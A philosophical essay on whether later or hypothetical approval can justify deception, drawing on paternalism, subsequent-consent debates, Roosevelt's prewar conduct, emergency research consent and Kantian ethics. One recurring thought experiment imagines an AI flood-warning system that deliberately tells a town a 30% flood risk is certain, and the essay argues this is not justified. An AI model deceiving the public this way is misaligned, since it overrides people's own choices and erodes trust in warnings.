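# Can a population's later approval justify deceiving it?

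## What does it mean to justify a deception by later approval?

Someone who justifies a deception by later approval admits that it planted a false belief, but argues that the people deceived will approve when they learn the truth, or would approve if they were told. Friends who plan surprise parties rely on this defence without much thought. Doctors have relied on it when they hid a diagnosis, and at least one well-known historian has used it to defend a president who misled voters while leading the country towards war.

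The defence from later approval lets the people who were deceived decide whether the deception was justified. A deceiver could instead argue that the lie did more good than harm, or that the person deceived had no right to the truth (as when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding). Neither of those defences gives any weight to what the deceived think. Much of the appeal of later approval is that it seems to let someone deceive people and still respect their judgement. Whether it does depends largely on what "approval" means.

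### The terms

Deception here means intentionally causing someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false, by lying or by other means. A woman who leaves the radio on when she goes away for the weekend, so that burglars will think someone is home, deceives them without saying a word. This definition excludes honest mistakes, and a lie that nobody believes counts only as attempted deception.

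*Later approval* is a favourable judgement of the deception that the deceived actually give after they learn of it. Suppose Ana's friends tell her they are taking her to a quiet dinner, but forty people are waiting at the restaurant. Once she gets over the shock, she says she is glad nobody told her. This counts as later approval only if she knows about the trick and approves of it, rather than just enjoying the party. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Consent* (1998), the political philosopher A. John Simmons lists knowledge among the conditions of binding consent. If someone has misled a person about an arrangement, her apparent agreement may not bind her. Ana therefore did not agree to the deception by getting into the car, because she still believed she was going to a quiet dinner. Philosophers call consent given after the act "subsequent consent", and they dispute whether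 it can change the moral standing of something already done.

*Hypothetical approval* is the approval that deceived people would give if they learned of the deception, whether or not they ever do. Suppose a man assures his dying mother that the family shop is doing well, although it closed in the spring. She dies believing him, and he feels sure that she would have understood. Perhaps she would have, but only the person who lied to her is vouching for it. Lerner, in *Hope and Reality Lou Gehrig’s Way*, describes a real case in which such approval seems doubtful. When the baseball player Lou Gehrig was dying of a paralysing illness, his doctor encouraged him with the story of another patient who had improved, though the doctor knew that this patient must have had a different kind of paralysis. Gehrig's wife wanted the doctor to keep up the hope, but Gehrig himself wrote in March 1940 to ask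 for the doctor's honest conclusion, which makes it harder to claim that he would have approved of the deception.

*Ratification* is later approval that is claimed to make the earlier act acceptable or binding. *Waiver* is giving up a complaint or a claim to compensation, without making the act right when it was done. Suppose a cook persuades the owner of his restaurant to buy a new oven by falsely telling her that the old one failed a safety check. She learns the truth after the new one arrives. If she says that he did right and that the purchase stands as her own decision, she ratifies what he did. If she says that he had no business lying to her, but that she will keep the oven and drop the matter, she waives her complaint. In both cases the oven stays and the cook keeps his job, so an outsider might not be able to tell which happened. Silence after a disclosure is therefore weak evidence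 of approval.

*Advance authorisation* is public agreement, given beforehand, to a rule that permits a stated kind of deception. For example, a company's staff might vote to let the security team send them fake phishing emails. An employee who falls for one two months later had accepted this kind of trick, even though she did not know when it would come. Private requests can come close to this. The physician Mack Lipkin, in *On Telling Patients the Truth*, recalls a philosopher with cancer who said he wanted to know the truth about his condition unless it was cancer. The philosopher spoke only for himself, and he asked for silence, which falls short of permission to lie to him. Advance authorisation is an alternative to later approval, since a deceiver who has it does not need to guess what people will think afterwards.

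### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the defence runs as follows.

1. An act does not wrong a person who would endorse it with full knowledge of the facts.
2. The people whom this deception misleads would endorse it with full knowledge of the facts.
3. Therefore this deception does not wrong them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. The first premise is a moral principle, which no survey could settle. The second is a prediction about particular people, and the deceiver has to make it before anyone can check it.

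Both premises use the word "would", so the argument depends on hypothetical approval, not on anything the deceived later say. Actual approval can play two roles. It can be evidence for the second premise, since if Ana said she was glad, presumably she was always going to endorse the trick. Or someone can make the more ambitious claim that her approval itself justifies the trick, which became acceptable when she ratified it. If approval is only evidence, a deceiver who is confident enough of it need not disclose anything, whereas if approval is what justifies the deception, nobody can know at the time of acting whether it is acceptable, because that depends on approval not yet given. It is easy to confuse the two roles and claim both the confidence that the first allows and the respect for people's actual verdict that belongs to the second.

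To say that people would approve of a deception is to appeal to hypothetical consent, which Simmons says may mean what fully rational people would agree to, what real people could or would have agreed to under pressure to consent, or what real people would have agreed to had they been able. He thinks only the last is a genuine appeal to consent, as when someone unconscious after an injury is given medical treatment. The other two amount to arguing that an arrangement is good, whatever anybody consents to. Most people whom a government or a machine deceives are able to answer questions, but asking them about the lie would spoil it. It is not obvious that this puts them in the same position as the unconscious patient.

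The conclusion is also limited to the people who would endorse the deception. It does not cover bystanders whom the deception harms or members of the same public who would object.

The argument that later approval justifies a deception often comes with a second claim, that *disclosing the deception later makes the deceiver accountable for it*. An actor is accountable, in the sense used here, when it must explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The second claim needs its own defence, because establishing either claim does not help to establish the other. A minister may have to answer in court for a lie that no citizen would ever endorse, while a friend may answer to nobody for a lie that everyone endorses.

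### The flood warning

In a hypothetical case, an AI system issues flood warnings to a town of 100,000 people. It estimates a 30% chance of a severe flood. If it gives an honest warning, 50,000 people will leave, but 90,000 will leave if it says the flood is certain. The system chooses to say the flood is certain and plans to reveal the overstatement after twelve months.

This is a deception whether or not a flood happens, because the system believes that the statement "a flood is certain" is false. A flood the next day would not change the fact that the evidence had not made it certain.

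Assume that everyone who would heed the honest warning also heeds the false one. Then 50,000 people acquire a false belief but leave as they would have anyway, and another 40,000 leave only because of the overstatement. The last 10,000 stay, and the system tried but failed to deceive those of them who did not believe the announcement. If the flood comes, 10,000 people are in the town instead of 50,000. Since the chance of a flood is 30%, the expected number of people in its path falls from 15,000 to 3,000. But there is a 70% chance that the extra 40,000 leave their homes for nothing, which is 28,000 needless departures in expectation. The case does not specify how many people the flood would kill or how much leaving would harm a family, so these figures alone cannot show that the overstatement was worth it.

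If the flood came, some of the 40,000 townspeople learn after the twelve months that they probably owe their lives to a falsehood. If it did not, they learn that what they took for a bad forecast was a deliberate falsehood. They might well approve in the first case and not in the second, even though the system made the same announcement on the same evidence in both. The phrase "full knowledge of the facts" is therefore ambiguous. If it includes knowledge of how things turned out, then whether the system wronged the townspeople depends partly on the weather. If it covers only what the system could have known when it spoke, then people who have seen the outcome are poorly placed to give the verdict the argument needs, because they would have to set aside the thing they are most likely to be grateful or angry about.

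Whether later approval justifies the overstatement also depends heavily on why half the town would stay after an honest warning. Some people may not understand what a 30% chance of a severe flood means, and the overstatement might lead them to the choice they would have made if they had understood it better. Others may understand the risk and decide to stay because they have livestock to look after or a relative who cannot travel. The overstatement overrides their decision, and the second premise is much harder to believe of them.

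Governments have reasoned similarly about real populations. History News Network's *When Do Leaders Fearmonger?* describes the reasoning that ordinary citizens may be too ignorant, stupid or cowardly to face a threat, so leaders must frighten them into facing it. This reasoning overlooks citizens who understand the threat but disagree about what to do. The article's example is the Truman administration in the spring of 1950, when senior officials doubted that the public would fully support a large increase in defence spending and thought a "psychological scare campaign" necessary.

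### Deceptions that the deceiver means to keep up

The plan for the flood system includes a date for telling the truth. This is a scheduled disclosure, a commitment made before or during a deception to reveal it at a set time or on a set event. Many deceivers have no such plan, and Plato's noble lie, the most famous deception in political philosophy, would fail if anyone carried one out.

In the third book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes a "noble lie" for the ideal city. The citizens are to believe that they grew inside the earth, their common mother, and that their upbringing was a kind of dream. They are also to believe that the god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into the soldiers who assist them, and iron or bronze into the farmers and craftsmen. Socrates intends the story to make them care for the city and one another, and accept their places in it. He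 would like even the rulers to believe it. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation could, but thinks their descendants might.

If the plan works, eventually nobody will know that the story is false, so nobody could disclose it. Citizens then cannot later approve of the deception, and a defender of the noble lie can appeal only to hypothetical approval. Even that is hard to determine, because the citizens grew up on the story and it shaped what they value.

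Whether a deceiver intends to tell people the truth later affects how the deception can be defended at the time. A deceiver who plans to tell them can at least claim to be submitting to their judgment. Without that plan, the deceiver alone decides whether they would approve. The intention doesn't determine what happens, since secrets get out and promised disclosures may never come.

### Bailey on Roosevelt

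Thomas Bailey gave the argument one of its plainest historical statements in *The Man in the Street* (1948), a book on American public opinion and foreign policy. Bailey was an established figure whose textbook of American diplomatic history supplanted the more traditional one in the field, according to Reed's *Imagining The American Pageant* (2019). He was writing about Franklin Roosevelt's conduct before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, while most Americans wanted to stay out of the war. The journalist William Henry Chamberlin reprints the passage, with some cuts, in *America's Second Crusade* (1950), a hostile account of Roosevelt's policy.

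Bailey, who sympathised with Roosevelt's policy, grants that the president repeatedly deceived the public, and compares him to a physician who lies to a patient for the patient's own good. (Plato's Socrates makes a similar comparison when he allows rulers to use falsehood as a doctor uses drugs.) Bailey argues that an open attempt to lead the country into war would have failed, and that Roosevelt would almost certainly have lost the 1940 election because of it. He admits that a president who cannot trust the people with the truth shows some lack of faith in democracy. But he thinks the masses are shortsighted, and that statesmen must therefore "deceive them into an awareness of their own long run interests". He concludes that Roosevelt had to do this, "and who shall say that posterity will not thank him for it?" Chamberlin calls this conception "somewhat Machiavellian".

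With his closing question, Bailey challenges critics to show that posterity won't be thankful, which is a much easier position to defend than a prediction that it will be. Thanks would also not amount to endorsement, since someone can be glad that the United States fought Germany and still object to how it entered the war. By the definition above, later approval has to come from the people who were deceived. Posterity consists mostly of people who were not voters in 1940, and some of those voters died in the war.

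Scholars disagree about how much Roosevelt deceived the public. His campaign pledges are on record, and Chamberlin quotes him telling a Boston audience, days before the election, that their boys would not be sent into any foreign wars. In an interview with Laurence Rees, the historian Robert Dallek says that Roosevelt had earlier made an exception in case of attack, but dropped it because he feared that his opponent might win. Dallek has no doubt that Roosevelt was willing to deceive the public, though he rejects the theory that Roosevelt conspired to allow the attack on Pearl Harbor. Scholars disagree more sharply about 1941. The political scientist John Schuessler (2010), in *The Deception Dividend*, argues that by that autumn Roosevelt welcomed American entry into the war and tried to manufacture events to bring it about. Dan Reiter, whose reply is discussed at length in *Democracy, Deception,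 and Entry into War* (McAllister, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2013), maintains that Roosevelt's policies towards Germany and Japan were public and popular, and that fear of exposure deters elected leaders from deception. If Reiter is right, there was much less deception for later generations to approve of than Bailey supposed.

Schuessler himself concludes that deception may sometimes be in the national interest, which is a claim about benefits and does not depend on anyone's approval. In a later book he comes closer to Bailey. *Roundtable 9-21* (McAllister, Caverley and colleagues, 2017) quotes his view that leaders who deceive are taking a calculated risk, because they expect the war to go well and the public to be forgiving after a victory. Jonathan Caverley, one of the reviewers, concludes that leaders are punished for failed wars rather than for lies. James McAllister observes that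 Roosevelt has escaped much of the scrutiny that fell on presidents whose deceptions ended in defeat, because his war ended in victory. As with the flood warning, the public's reaction depends on how events turn out, in this case the war rather than the weather. Forgiveness after a victory also looks more like waiver than ratification, since a public can let the matter drop without deciding that its president was right to deceive it.

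## Can consent given afterwards make an earlier act permissible?

Some philosophers think that consenting to an act afterwards can make it permissible, which goes further than letting the matter drop. They developed this idea in a debate about paternalism, which is interference with someone's liberty for that person's own good. Their examples mostly involve force rather than lies, but the person who interferes makes much the same claim as a deceiver, that he acted without agreement but expects to get it later.

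### The parent's wager

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin argues that parents are entitled to restrict their children mainly because children lack some of the abilities needed to make fully rational decisions, which exposes them to serious dangers. He adds that the parents' power is morally limited by the idea that the child will eventually see that they were right. A parent who restricts a child is wagering that this will happen. Dworkin calls this later recognition "future-oriented consent" because it concerns what the child will come to welcome rather than what the child welcomes now.

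On this view, a father who makes his daughter brush her teeth is betting on what she will think at twenty-five. He may interfere because she is four, not because she will later approve, and the bet only rules out restrictions that she would never come to accept. Dworkin is also wary of applying the idea to adults. He notes that some philosophers have argued that adults reason badly too, so coercing them merely makes them do what they would do if fully rational. He sees nothing to gain from disguising interference in this way. Bailey's talk of shortsighted masses comes close to doing so. For adults, Dworkin is more comfortable with agreement given beforehand, as when Odysseus orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas.

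Rosemary Carter gave later consent a much larger role. In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) starts from the idea that coercing people for their own good apparently violates their right to be left alone. She holds that a condition based on actual consent is both necessary and sufficient to justify such coercion. As Donald Van De Veer (1979) describes it in his critical reply, *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter's condition requires that the person explicitly consent before or after the interference, or be disposed afterwards to consent when asked or when given a relevant piece of information.

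The last clause covers people who never actually consent. It also seems to suit deceivers very well, since a deceived person always lacks relevant information. But a disposition to consent is close to hypothetical approval, which has its own problems. Carter's more distinctive claim is that explicit consent given afterwards can justify an earlier act.

### Consenting to the past

Van De Veer objects that it makes no sense for later consent to make an earlier act permissible. A person who can give up a right keeps it until she does. Someone who gives up her right on Friday still had it on Monday, so whoever interfered with her on Monday violated it. He finds it "surpassingly mysterious" how Friday's consent could alter that, and wonders whether it would require causes to work backwards in time.

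Before 2009, most philosophers who mentioned subsequent consent did so only to dismiss it. Eric Chwang tries to revive the idea in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) by arguing that every objection to later consent has a counterpart for consent given beforehand. For example, one critic worries that people remember their upbringing too fondly and so consent too readily to what their parents did. Chwang replies that people are also too optimistic about the future and agree to things without thinking about the drawbacks, yet nobody concludes that prior consent never counts.

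Chwang answers the charge of incoherence by arguing that to consent to something is essentially not to mind it, and that a person who doesn't mind gives up the right to press charges or demand compensation. Not minding is a definite attitude, so someone who has never thought about the matter does not have it, but a person can take this attitude towards something that has already happened. Chwang's example is a graduate student who cited a draft of his article in a dissertation and only then asked for permission. Chwang had no wish to see the draft cited, but he didn't mind and told the student so. He thinks that prior consent also gets its moral force only from not minding. If so, it should not matter whether the attitude comes before or after the act.

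### Gratitude is the wrong attitude

In a later book, *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986), Van De Veer imagines a gang of hoodlums knocking out a man who is on his way to catch a plane. The plane later explodes, killing everyone on board. The man is grateful that the gang stopped him, but it is hard to believe that his gratitude gave them permission to hit him.

Chwang agrees, and thinks the case shows that gratitude and consent are different. The man can be delighted to be alive and still insist that the gang wronged him and owes him compensation. Chwang adds a case in which a poisonous scorpion crawls into someone's bag and a prankster, unaware of it, throws the bag into a river. The owner, who didn't know about the scorpion either, can be glad of the result and still ask the prankster to pay for the bag. People can also consent without being glad, as when someone agrees to eat at a friend's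 favourite restaurant but would rather go to his own favourite.

If Chwang is right, anyone who defends a deception by citing later approval is citing the wrong attitude. He says that approval, like gratitude, involves wanting the thing approved of, and consent does not. One citizen might be pleased that a president lied and still want him impeached for it. Another might think the lie was stupid but let it go, and only this second citizen would have consented in Chwang's sense. So even on the view of Chwang, a determined defender of subsequent consent, a poll showing that most people were happy about a deception would be little evidence of whether they had consented to it.

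### Permission or waiver?

Giving up a claim to compensation is waiver, which does not make the original act right. Chwang needs later consent to amount to permission. If a woman lends her neighbour her car for a week, she has no claim against him for taking it, because she said he could. Now suppose he takes it on Monday without asking, and on Friday she tells him she doesn't mind. If she was entitled on Wednesday to demand the car back and the price of her taxis, then he had wronged her, and on Friday she gave up a claim that his wrong had created. If what she would say on Friday meant that she was not entitled to these, then she had no grounds for complaint on Wednesday, even though she had not yet given him permission, and it is unclear what she gave up on Friday.

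Chwang is willing to accept that what someone may do now can depend on the future. His example is a bank loan, which he can take out today because he will later repay it with interest. But the bank agrees to the loan today, and a man who takes the money without that agreement has not borrowed it, even if he returns it with interest. *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* (Gunderson 2008) reports a similar argument made in 1994 by Tziporah Kasachkoff, another critic of subsequent consent. She argued that an owner's later approval of a theft cannot turn it into borrowing. Martin Gunderson thinks this follows from the purpose of rights. A right that others may not cross without a person's consent would give her little protection if everyone had to wait and see whether she would consent in the future.

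The most recent criticism is in Angela Sun's *Can Consent be Irrevocable?* (2025), which describes a patient with a broken nose who agrees to surgery to restore its function but clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether people will like their results, does the cosmetic work anyway, and the patient wakes up and loves his new nose. Sun thinks the surgeon has seriously wronged him, even though he is happy and will not press charges. In a second version, the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges, and after a few years he no longer minds. On Chwang's account, the surgeon did nothing wrong in this version either. Sun finds that implausible, and I suspect most people who imagine themselves as the patient will too.

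Sun restricts her argument to high-stakes consent about people's bodies, so her cases do not show that later consent never works. Chwang's example of the cited draft supports his view much better, but so little was at stake that it is hard to tell whether the later consent made the citation permissible or was only a decision not to object. Ana's surprise party is similar. If her friends did nothing wrong, though, the likely reasons were already true before she walked into the restaurant. They knew she enjoys surprises, and a false belief about dinner would do her very little harm.

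Chwang describes waiver well, but I don't think he has shown that it retroactively makes the act permissible. In most cases where it seems to, the act was harmless or welcome from the start.

### When the consent never comes, or does not last

Someone who interferes with another person, expecting their later consent, may never get it. Van De Veer points out that lightning or, more likely, a car might strike the other person before they can consent, so whether the interference was permissible would depend on luck.

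Chwang replies that we can judge an act by how things turn out or by what the agent could reasonably expect. If we judge by how things turn out, prior consent depends on luck too. Suppose a patient refuses an operation, but someone tricks the surgeon into believing the patient agreed. The surgeon then operates without consent through no fault of her own. If we judge by reasonable expectations, the surgeon acts permissibly, but so does someone who had every reason to expect later consent from a man who was killed by lightning before he could give it. On either standard, Chwang says, either both prior and later consent can make an act permissible or neither can.

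The symmetry has a drawback. If reasonable expectation is what counts, then, as Chwang acknowledges, the justified expectation of consent makes an act permissible, and consent itself does not. A deceiver who appeals to later consent therefore relies on his own forecast and not on what the deceived people say. The surgeon can check whether her patient has agreed by rereading the form or asking, but nobody can check a forecast of consent that way before acting on it. Chwang accepts that later consent may be riskier to rely on in practice, but concludes only that people should rely on it when they can predict it well.

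His example of a predictable case comes from John Stuart Mill. An officer sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and, having no time to warn him, seizes him and turns him back. The man will almost certainly not mind once he hears about the bridge, but this is probably not what justifies the officer. According to the Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, if the man condemns the interference afterwards, it would be wrong to stop him a second time, but the officer was still justified the first time, provided he did not know that the man would object. If that is right, the man's ignorance and the lack of time seem to justify the officer, whatever the man says later. Thaddeus Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, extends this doubt to other attempts to justify overriding people's own choices by claiming that they have in some sense consented. He finds that even the few successful attempts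 ultimately depend on the good that the interference does.

A very reliable forecast of later consent may not be enough either. In *Fickle Consent*, Tom Dougherty describes a friend, Alfred, who has long wanted an earring and has an appointment to get his ear pierced today. This morning he loses his nerve and cancels. He always does this and later regains his courage, so his friend knows he will say it would have been fine to go ahead. Dougherty thinks piercing the ear would obviously be wrong. He thinks the same about taking a shortcut across a neighbour's lawn after she has withdrawn her permission because of a misunderstanding that she will soon clear up. He argues that, outside binding contracts, a refusal made in a suitable state of mind counts for more than consent given earlier or expected later, though he leaves open whether consent can be given after the act at all.

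Alfred changes his mind twice, and Kasachkoff asks what to do about people who keep changing theirs. Someone might be grateful for an interference at first, then regret it when his values change again. Chwang responds that people also change their minds before an act, and that their latest opinion doesn't always count most. For example, a person might say no when sober and yes a day later when drunk. Chwang admits he cannot say in general which opinion should count.

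He is right that the puzzle is not unique to later consent, but it seems worse there. As long as the act lies in the future, each change of mind can still affect what happens, and the act itself brings the matter to a close. Nothing comparable closes the period afterwards. The people in the flood-warning case might forgive the system when it reveals the overstatement, and take it back two years later when they ignore a genuine alarm because of it. It would be strange if the announcement had been permissible in the meantime. (Chwang treats separately the case in which the interferer causes the change of mind, for instance by brainwashing.)

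### What the criminal law does

The most serious objection concerns rape. Suppose a man forces sex on women who refuse, and is justifiably confident that they will always change their attitude afterwards. If later consent made earlier acts permissible, he would apparently do nothing wrong.

Chwang makes two replies. First, he says we tend to imagine the women as welcoming the act in retrospect, which is not consent. If a woman neither wanted the act nor welcomed it, but afterwards did not mind, then "arguably" the man was permitted after all. I think this implication comes close to refuting the view. Second, he grants that the man acts wrongly, but says this is because a refusal in sexual matters typically outweighs consent given at some other time. If a woman agrees to sex on Monday and refuses on Tuesday, a man who goes ahead on Tuesday rapes her, and nobody infers from this that prior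 consent is worthless. This reply is better, but Chwang presents it as a special rule for sex, and Dougherty's examples, one of which concerns a lawn, suggest that refusals have this force in other matters too.

Jonathan Witmer-Rich (2011) writes in *It's Good to be Autonomous* that British and American criminal law gives no weight to consent given after the act. The law does not even reduce the offence to an attempt when the victim later consents. In 1860 a Vermont court stated that a woman's later consent had never been a legal excuse for rape.

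The few apparent exceptions concern property. In *Holsey v. State* (1908), a man in Georgia had ridden someone else's mule without permission. The owner offered him a choice between a whipping and paying for the animal, and he paid. The state convicted him anyway, but an appeal court reversed the conviction because the owner had acquiesced afterwards. The court limited its ruling to offences that wrong only a private owner. Even this case looks more like a settlement than retroactive permission, because the owner gave up his complaint in exchange for payment.

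Law is different from morality, and Chwang says he is not writing about law. But Witmer-Rich draws a more general lesson from the law, that whether later consent makes sense depends on why we value consent. Mill valued it because people are usually the best judges of their own interests. On that view, their judgement should count most after the event, just as someone can judge a film better after seeing it. Joel Feinberg and Joseph Raz instead connect consent with autonomy, the power to direct one's own life. Feinberg treats autonomy as a basic right, and Raz treats it as part of living well. Once an act has happened, a person can no longer decide whether it will happen, so consenting later gives her no control over it. Witmer-Rich thinks Raz explains existing law best, because the state's interest in keeping people autonomous also explains why the law seldom lets them bind themselves irrevocably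 in advance.

Someone who defends a deception by later approval has to choose between two arguments. He can argue that the deception served people's interests, and their approval may be good evidence that it did. But then he is defending the deception as beneficial, as Schuessler does, and has given up the claim that the deceived decided the matter for themselves. To keep that claim, he has to appeal to their authority over their own lives, but he asked for their approval only after the deception, when it was too late for them to use that authority.

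### Patients who could not be asked

Some hospitals use *deferred consent* in emergency research, which Chwang mentions as something that subsequent consent might justify. For example, a patient arrives in septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection, and is too confused to give informed consent. The treatment being studied must begin at once, so researchers enrol him in the trial without asking and seek consent later. Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues (2026) defend the practice in *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research* because even brief delays may harm patients, and relatives may be too distressed to discuss research. They say that deferred consent preserves autonomy.

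*Protocolized REDUction of Non‐Resuscitation Fluids in SEptic Shock Patients*, the protocol for a trial that compares ways of giving fluids, describes in unusual detail what researchers ask patients. They ask survivors for written consent to continue in the trial. If a patient refuses, they ask whether they may use the data they already have and whether they may still collect the trial's main outcome. If he refuses that too, they destroy everything except his initials, his sex, and the dates of his screening and withdrawal.

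These are real decisions, but they are all about what happens next. The patient cannot decide whether to have been in the trial, because by the time anyone asks him he has already received the treatment it assigned him. Even if he refuses, the few entries that remain in the trial's records show that he was once enrolled. Most of what is called deferred consent is therefore ordinary prior consent to the rest of the trial. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research*, which deals with brain injury, lists "consent to continued participation" as another name for the procedure, and that name seems to me more accurate.

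Researchers disagree about how much control over the data a refusal should give. *Effect of lung ultrasound-guided fluid deresuscitation on duration of ventilation*, a protocol for a trial in Dutch intensive care units, requires researchers to stop all study procedures if neither the patient nor a legal representative has consented within 48 hours. If the patient wakes up and declines, they destroy all the data they collected on him. In *Protocolized Evaluation of Permissive Blood Pressure Targets Versus Usual Care (PRESSURE)*, researchers ask a parent or guardian for consent, and they keep the data they collected before a refusal unless someone explicitly asks them to remove it. Both trials enrol patients before asking for consent, so a refusal cannot prevent enrolment.

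The practice also faces the problem in Van De Veer's lightning example, because many of these patients die before anyone can ask for their consent. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, a study connected with a Dutch trial, explains that Dutch law does not require consent in such cases. Researchers still process the data, since leaving out the patients who died could bias the results. Nobody runs the trials on the assumption that later consent makes enrolment permissible and that we should judge by how things turn out, which would imply that researchers wronged every patient who died before they could ask.

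Researchers may enrol the patient because he can't answer, the treatment can't wait, and a research ethics committee has examined and approved the plan. All of these conditions are met before the enrolment. *Guidance to inform research recruitment processes for studies involving critically ill patients* describes the committee's approval as a requirement, and advises staff to explain early in the later conversation why they did not ask beforehand. The patient's agreement at that point may relieve the researchers, but they did not need it to have acted properly. One could still object that a committee has no right to enrol strangers in experiments, but later consent from individual patients would not answer that objection, because it is about the rule itself.

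### What changes when the act is a deception

In a Dutch emergency trial, *FLUid management and InDividualized resuscitation in Sepsis (FLUIDS)*, staff tell the patient or a representative about the study whenever they can, and exclude the patient if either verbally refuses. The people running the flood-warning system cannot offer the same chance to refuse without revealing the deception.

So a deceived population differs from nearly everyone else in this debate. Alfred cancelled his appointment, and the patient with the broken nose said no to the cosmetic work. Their cases are disturbing because someone might ignore those refusals. The patient in septic shock had no chance to refuse, but that was because of his illness, and the researchers only had to decide what to do about it. The townspeople were awake and able to answer, but they could not refuse because the system had misled them. Their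 silence can hardly excuse the system in the way that the patient's silence can excuse the researchers.

Dougherty's principle protects people who refuse, and the townspeople did not refuse. But this does not seem to make deceiving them easier to justify than defying them. If it did, anyone who expected a refusal would have a reason to deceive people instead of asking them, and people would have the least protection when they were most likely to object.

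A deception also gets people to act, and later consent has to cover what they did as well as what they believed. Suppose a man in the town heard that the flood was certain, closed his shop, and spent a week in a motel with his children. Twelve months later he learns that the chance was 30%. He can choose not to make the system's owners pay his motel bill, and he can decide whether to trust its next warning, just as a recovered patient can decide whether to stay in a trial. He may sincerely say that he doesn't mind. But he never got to weigh a 30% chance of a flood against a week's sales, and he can't do so now.

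Using Carter's last clause to defend deception has the same problem. The man may well be disposed to consent once he receives the relevant information, but in Mill's case the officer has no time to pass it on before the traveller reaches the bridge. The flood-warning system had time to make an announcement, which could have included the 30% figure.

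## Is it enough that people would agree if they were told?

The man who closed his shop might say that he would have agreed to the overstatement if someone had explained the plan to him beforehand. Defenders of well-meant deception rely heavily on this kind of hypothetical agreement. Philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant reply that it is irrelevant, because nobody gave him the chance to agree.

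### Why the deceived cannot agree

Kant held that we must never treat people merely as means. One of his examples is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. According to Kant, the lender cannot possibly assent to this. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that we should take "cannot" strictly. If the only question were whether the victim minds, a thief would do nothing wrong when he stole something its owner was about to give him.

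Korsgaard thinks that people can assent to something only if they know what is going on and have some power over it. A lie rules this out. Suppose a lender sees through a borrower's false promise to repay but wants him to have the money anyway. If she tells him to forget the promise and take the cash, she is making him a gift. If she hands it over without comment, she is only pretending to accept his promise. Either way, her knowledge has changed the transaction, so she has not accepted a false promise. The lie works only if she doesn't know about it, and then she has no opportunity to agree to it.

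O'Neill (2004), in *A Kantian Approach to Famine Relief*, traces the problem to the deceiver's hidden intention. A customer who cashes a cheque uses the bank teller as a means, and the teller uses the customer to earn a living, but both consent to their part in the transaction. Someone who accepts a false promise does not know what the promiser intends, so she cannot, even in principle, consent to her part in his plan.

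These arguments challenge the first premise of the defence from later approval, that an act does not wrong a person who would endorse it if they knew all the facts. Korsgaard says outright that it doesn't matter whether the lender would have been happy to part with her money for good. The lender thought she was choosing to make a loan, and never got to choose what she helped to bring about. If Korsgaard is right, the objection would stand even if a survey proved that every resident of the town would have approved of the flood warning.

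The Kantian standard is very demanding. If Ana had known about her party, she could only have pretended to be surprised, so she could not have assented to the surprise either. Korsgaard accepts that such a surprise falls short of Kant's ideal, and that even embellishing a story to get the right reaction does too. Several philosophers have objected that if we may never treat people in ways they cannot consent to, we may not give CPR to an unconscious jogger. This is a serious problem for the Kantian test, but it does little to justify deception, because the jogger, like the patient in septic shock, was already unable to answer.

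Korsgaard allows some lies, because she treats Kant's ideal as a standard for ordinary life that people may depart from when they are dealing with evil. Her main example is a murderer who hides his purpose and asks at the door whether his victim is at home. The townspeople have no such purpose and have deceived nobody. She adds that the ideal also has implausible implications when natural conditions are unfavorable, so perhaps a flood would justify departing from it too. But even in the worst circumstances, she requires at minimum that nobody do what others in the same circumstances could not also do.

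The flood-warning system does not meet this requirement. If every such system announced that a flood was certain whenever the chance was 30%, about seven in ten announcements would be false alarms, and people would soon stop evacuating when they heard one. The overstatement can get 90,000 people to evacuate only because they are used to accurate warnings.

### Falsehoods that inform

A deceiver might answer that his falsehood will leave people better informed overall, and so better able to choose for themselves. In *Educational Falsehoods*, Lepoutre (2025) argues that experts may sometimes deceive the public about science for this reason. This is probably the strongest recent defence of deceiving people for their own good. He focuses on falsehoods that experts tell knowingly, when they could easily have said something more accurate, and without letting the audience see that they are false.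 A teacher who warns her class that she is simplifying deceives no one, so defending her would not show that deception can be justified.

Lepoutre describes three ways a falsehood can inform. It can simplify, as when a graphic shows the whole Earth in a single colour for each year's average temperature. This misrepresents the regions that have cooled, but lets viewers easily see the overall warming. A falsehood can also exaggerate. Suppose most scientists on a panel give similar estimates of future sea-level rise, and a colleague whose estimate is far from theirs lets the common figure stand as the panel's position. The public will think the panel agrees more than it does, but may also come to believe, correctly, that the evidence for the figure is strong. Finally, a falsehood can make something strange look familiar, as when communicators compare the atmosphere to a greenhouse or turn years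 of research into a story with a few heroes.

The "hole" in the ozone layer combines all three. In the 1980s scientists found that the ozone above Antarctica had become much thinner. There was no literal hole, and a referee objected to the word in the title of an early paper. NASA's satellite image used a single colour for a wide range of measurements, which made the thin area look sharply separate from the rest. Lepoutre argues that people who pictured a hole in a shield still understood that they had lost some of their protection against dangerous radiation. Atmospheric scientists knew the word was a metaphor, and he concedes that it is unclear how far anyone meant to deceive the public with it. He therefore also considers a version in which scientists insist the hole is literal because people would otherwise miss the danger.

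Lepoutre accepts that the scientists deceive people, since they intend people to believe something false as a step towards the truth. He tries to show that this deception is permissible. Some philosophers would deny that it is deception at all, because the scientists' ultimate aim is to get people to believe something true.

### What people could rationally accept

Lepoutre argues in part that the deceived could "plausibly and rationally assent" to a deception with this purpose. He contrasts a friend who lies to steal someone's savings with one who lies to arrange a birthday surprise. Discovering the first lie gives the victim a much stronger reason for distrust than discovering the second. He also replies to Korsgaard, who, as he reads her, requires us to treat people in ways they could rationally assent to. He says he could rationally assent, in advance, to his doctor telling him something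 false, provided believing it would help him make a better-informed decision.

This reply does not answer the objection. Korsgaard asks whether people can assent, meaning whether they are in a position to accept or refuse what is being done to them. A patient who does not know his doctor is lying can do neither, even if it would be sensible for him to accept.

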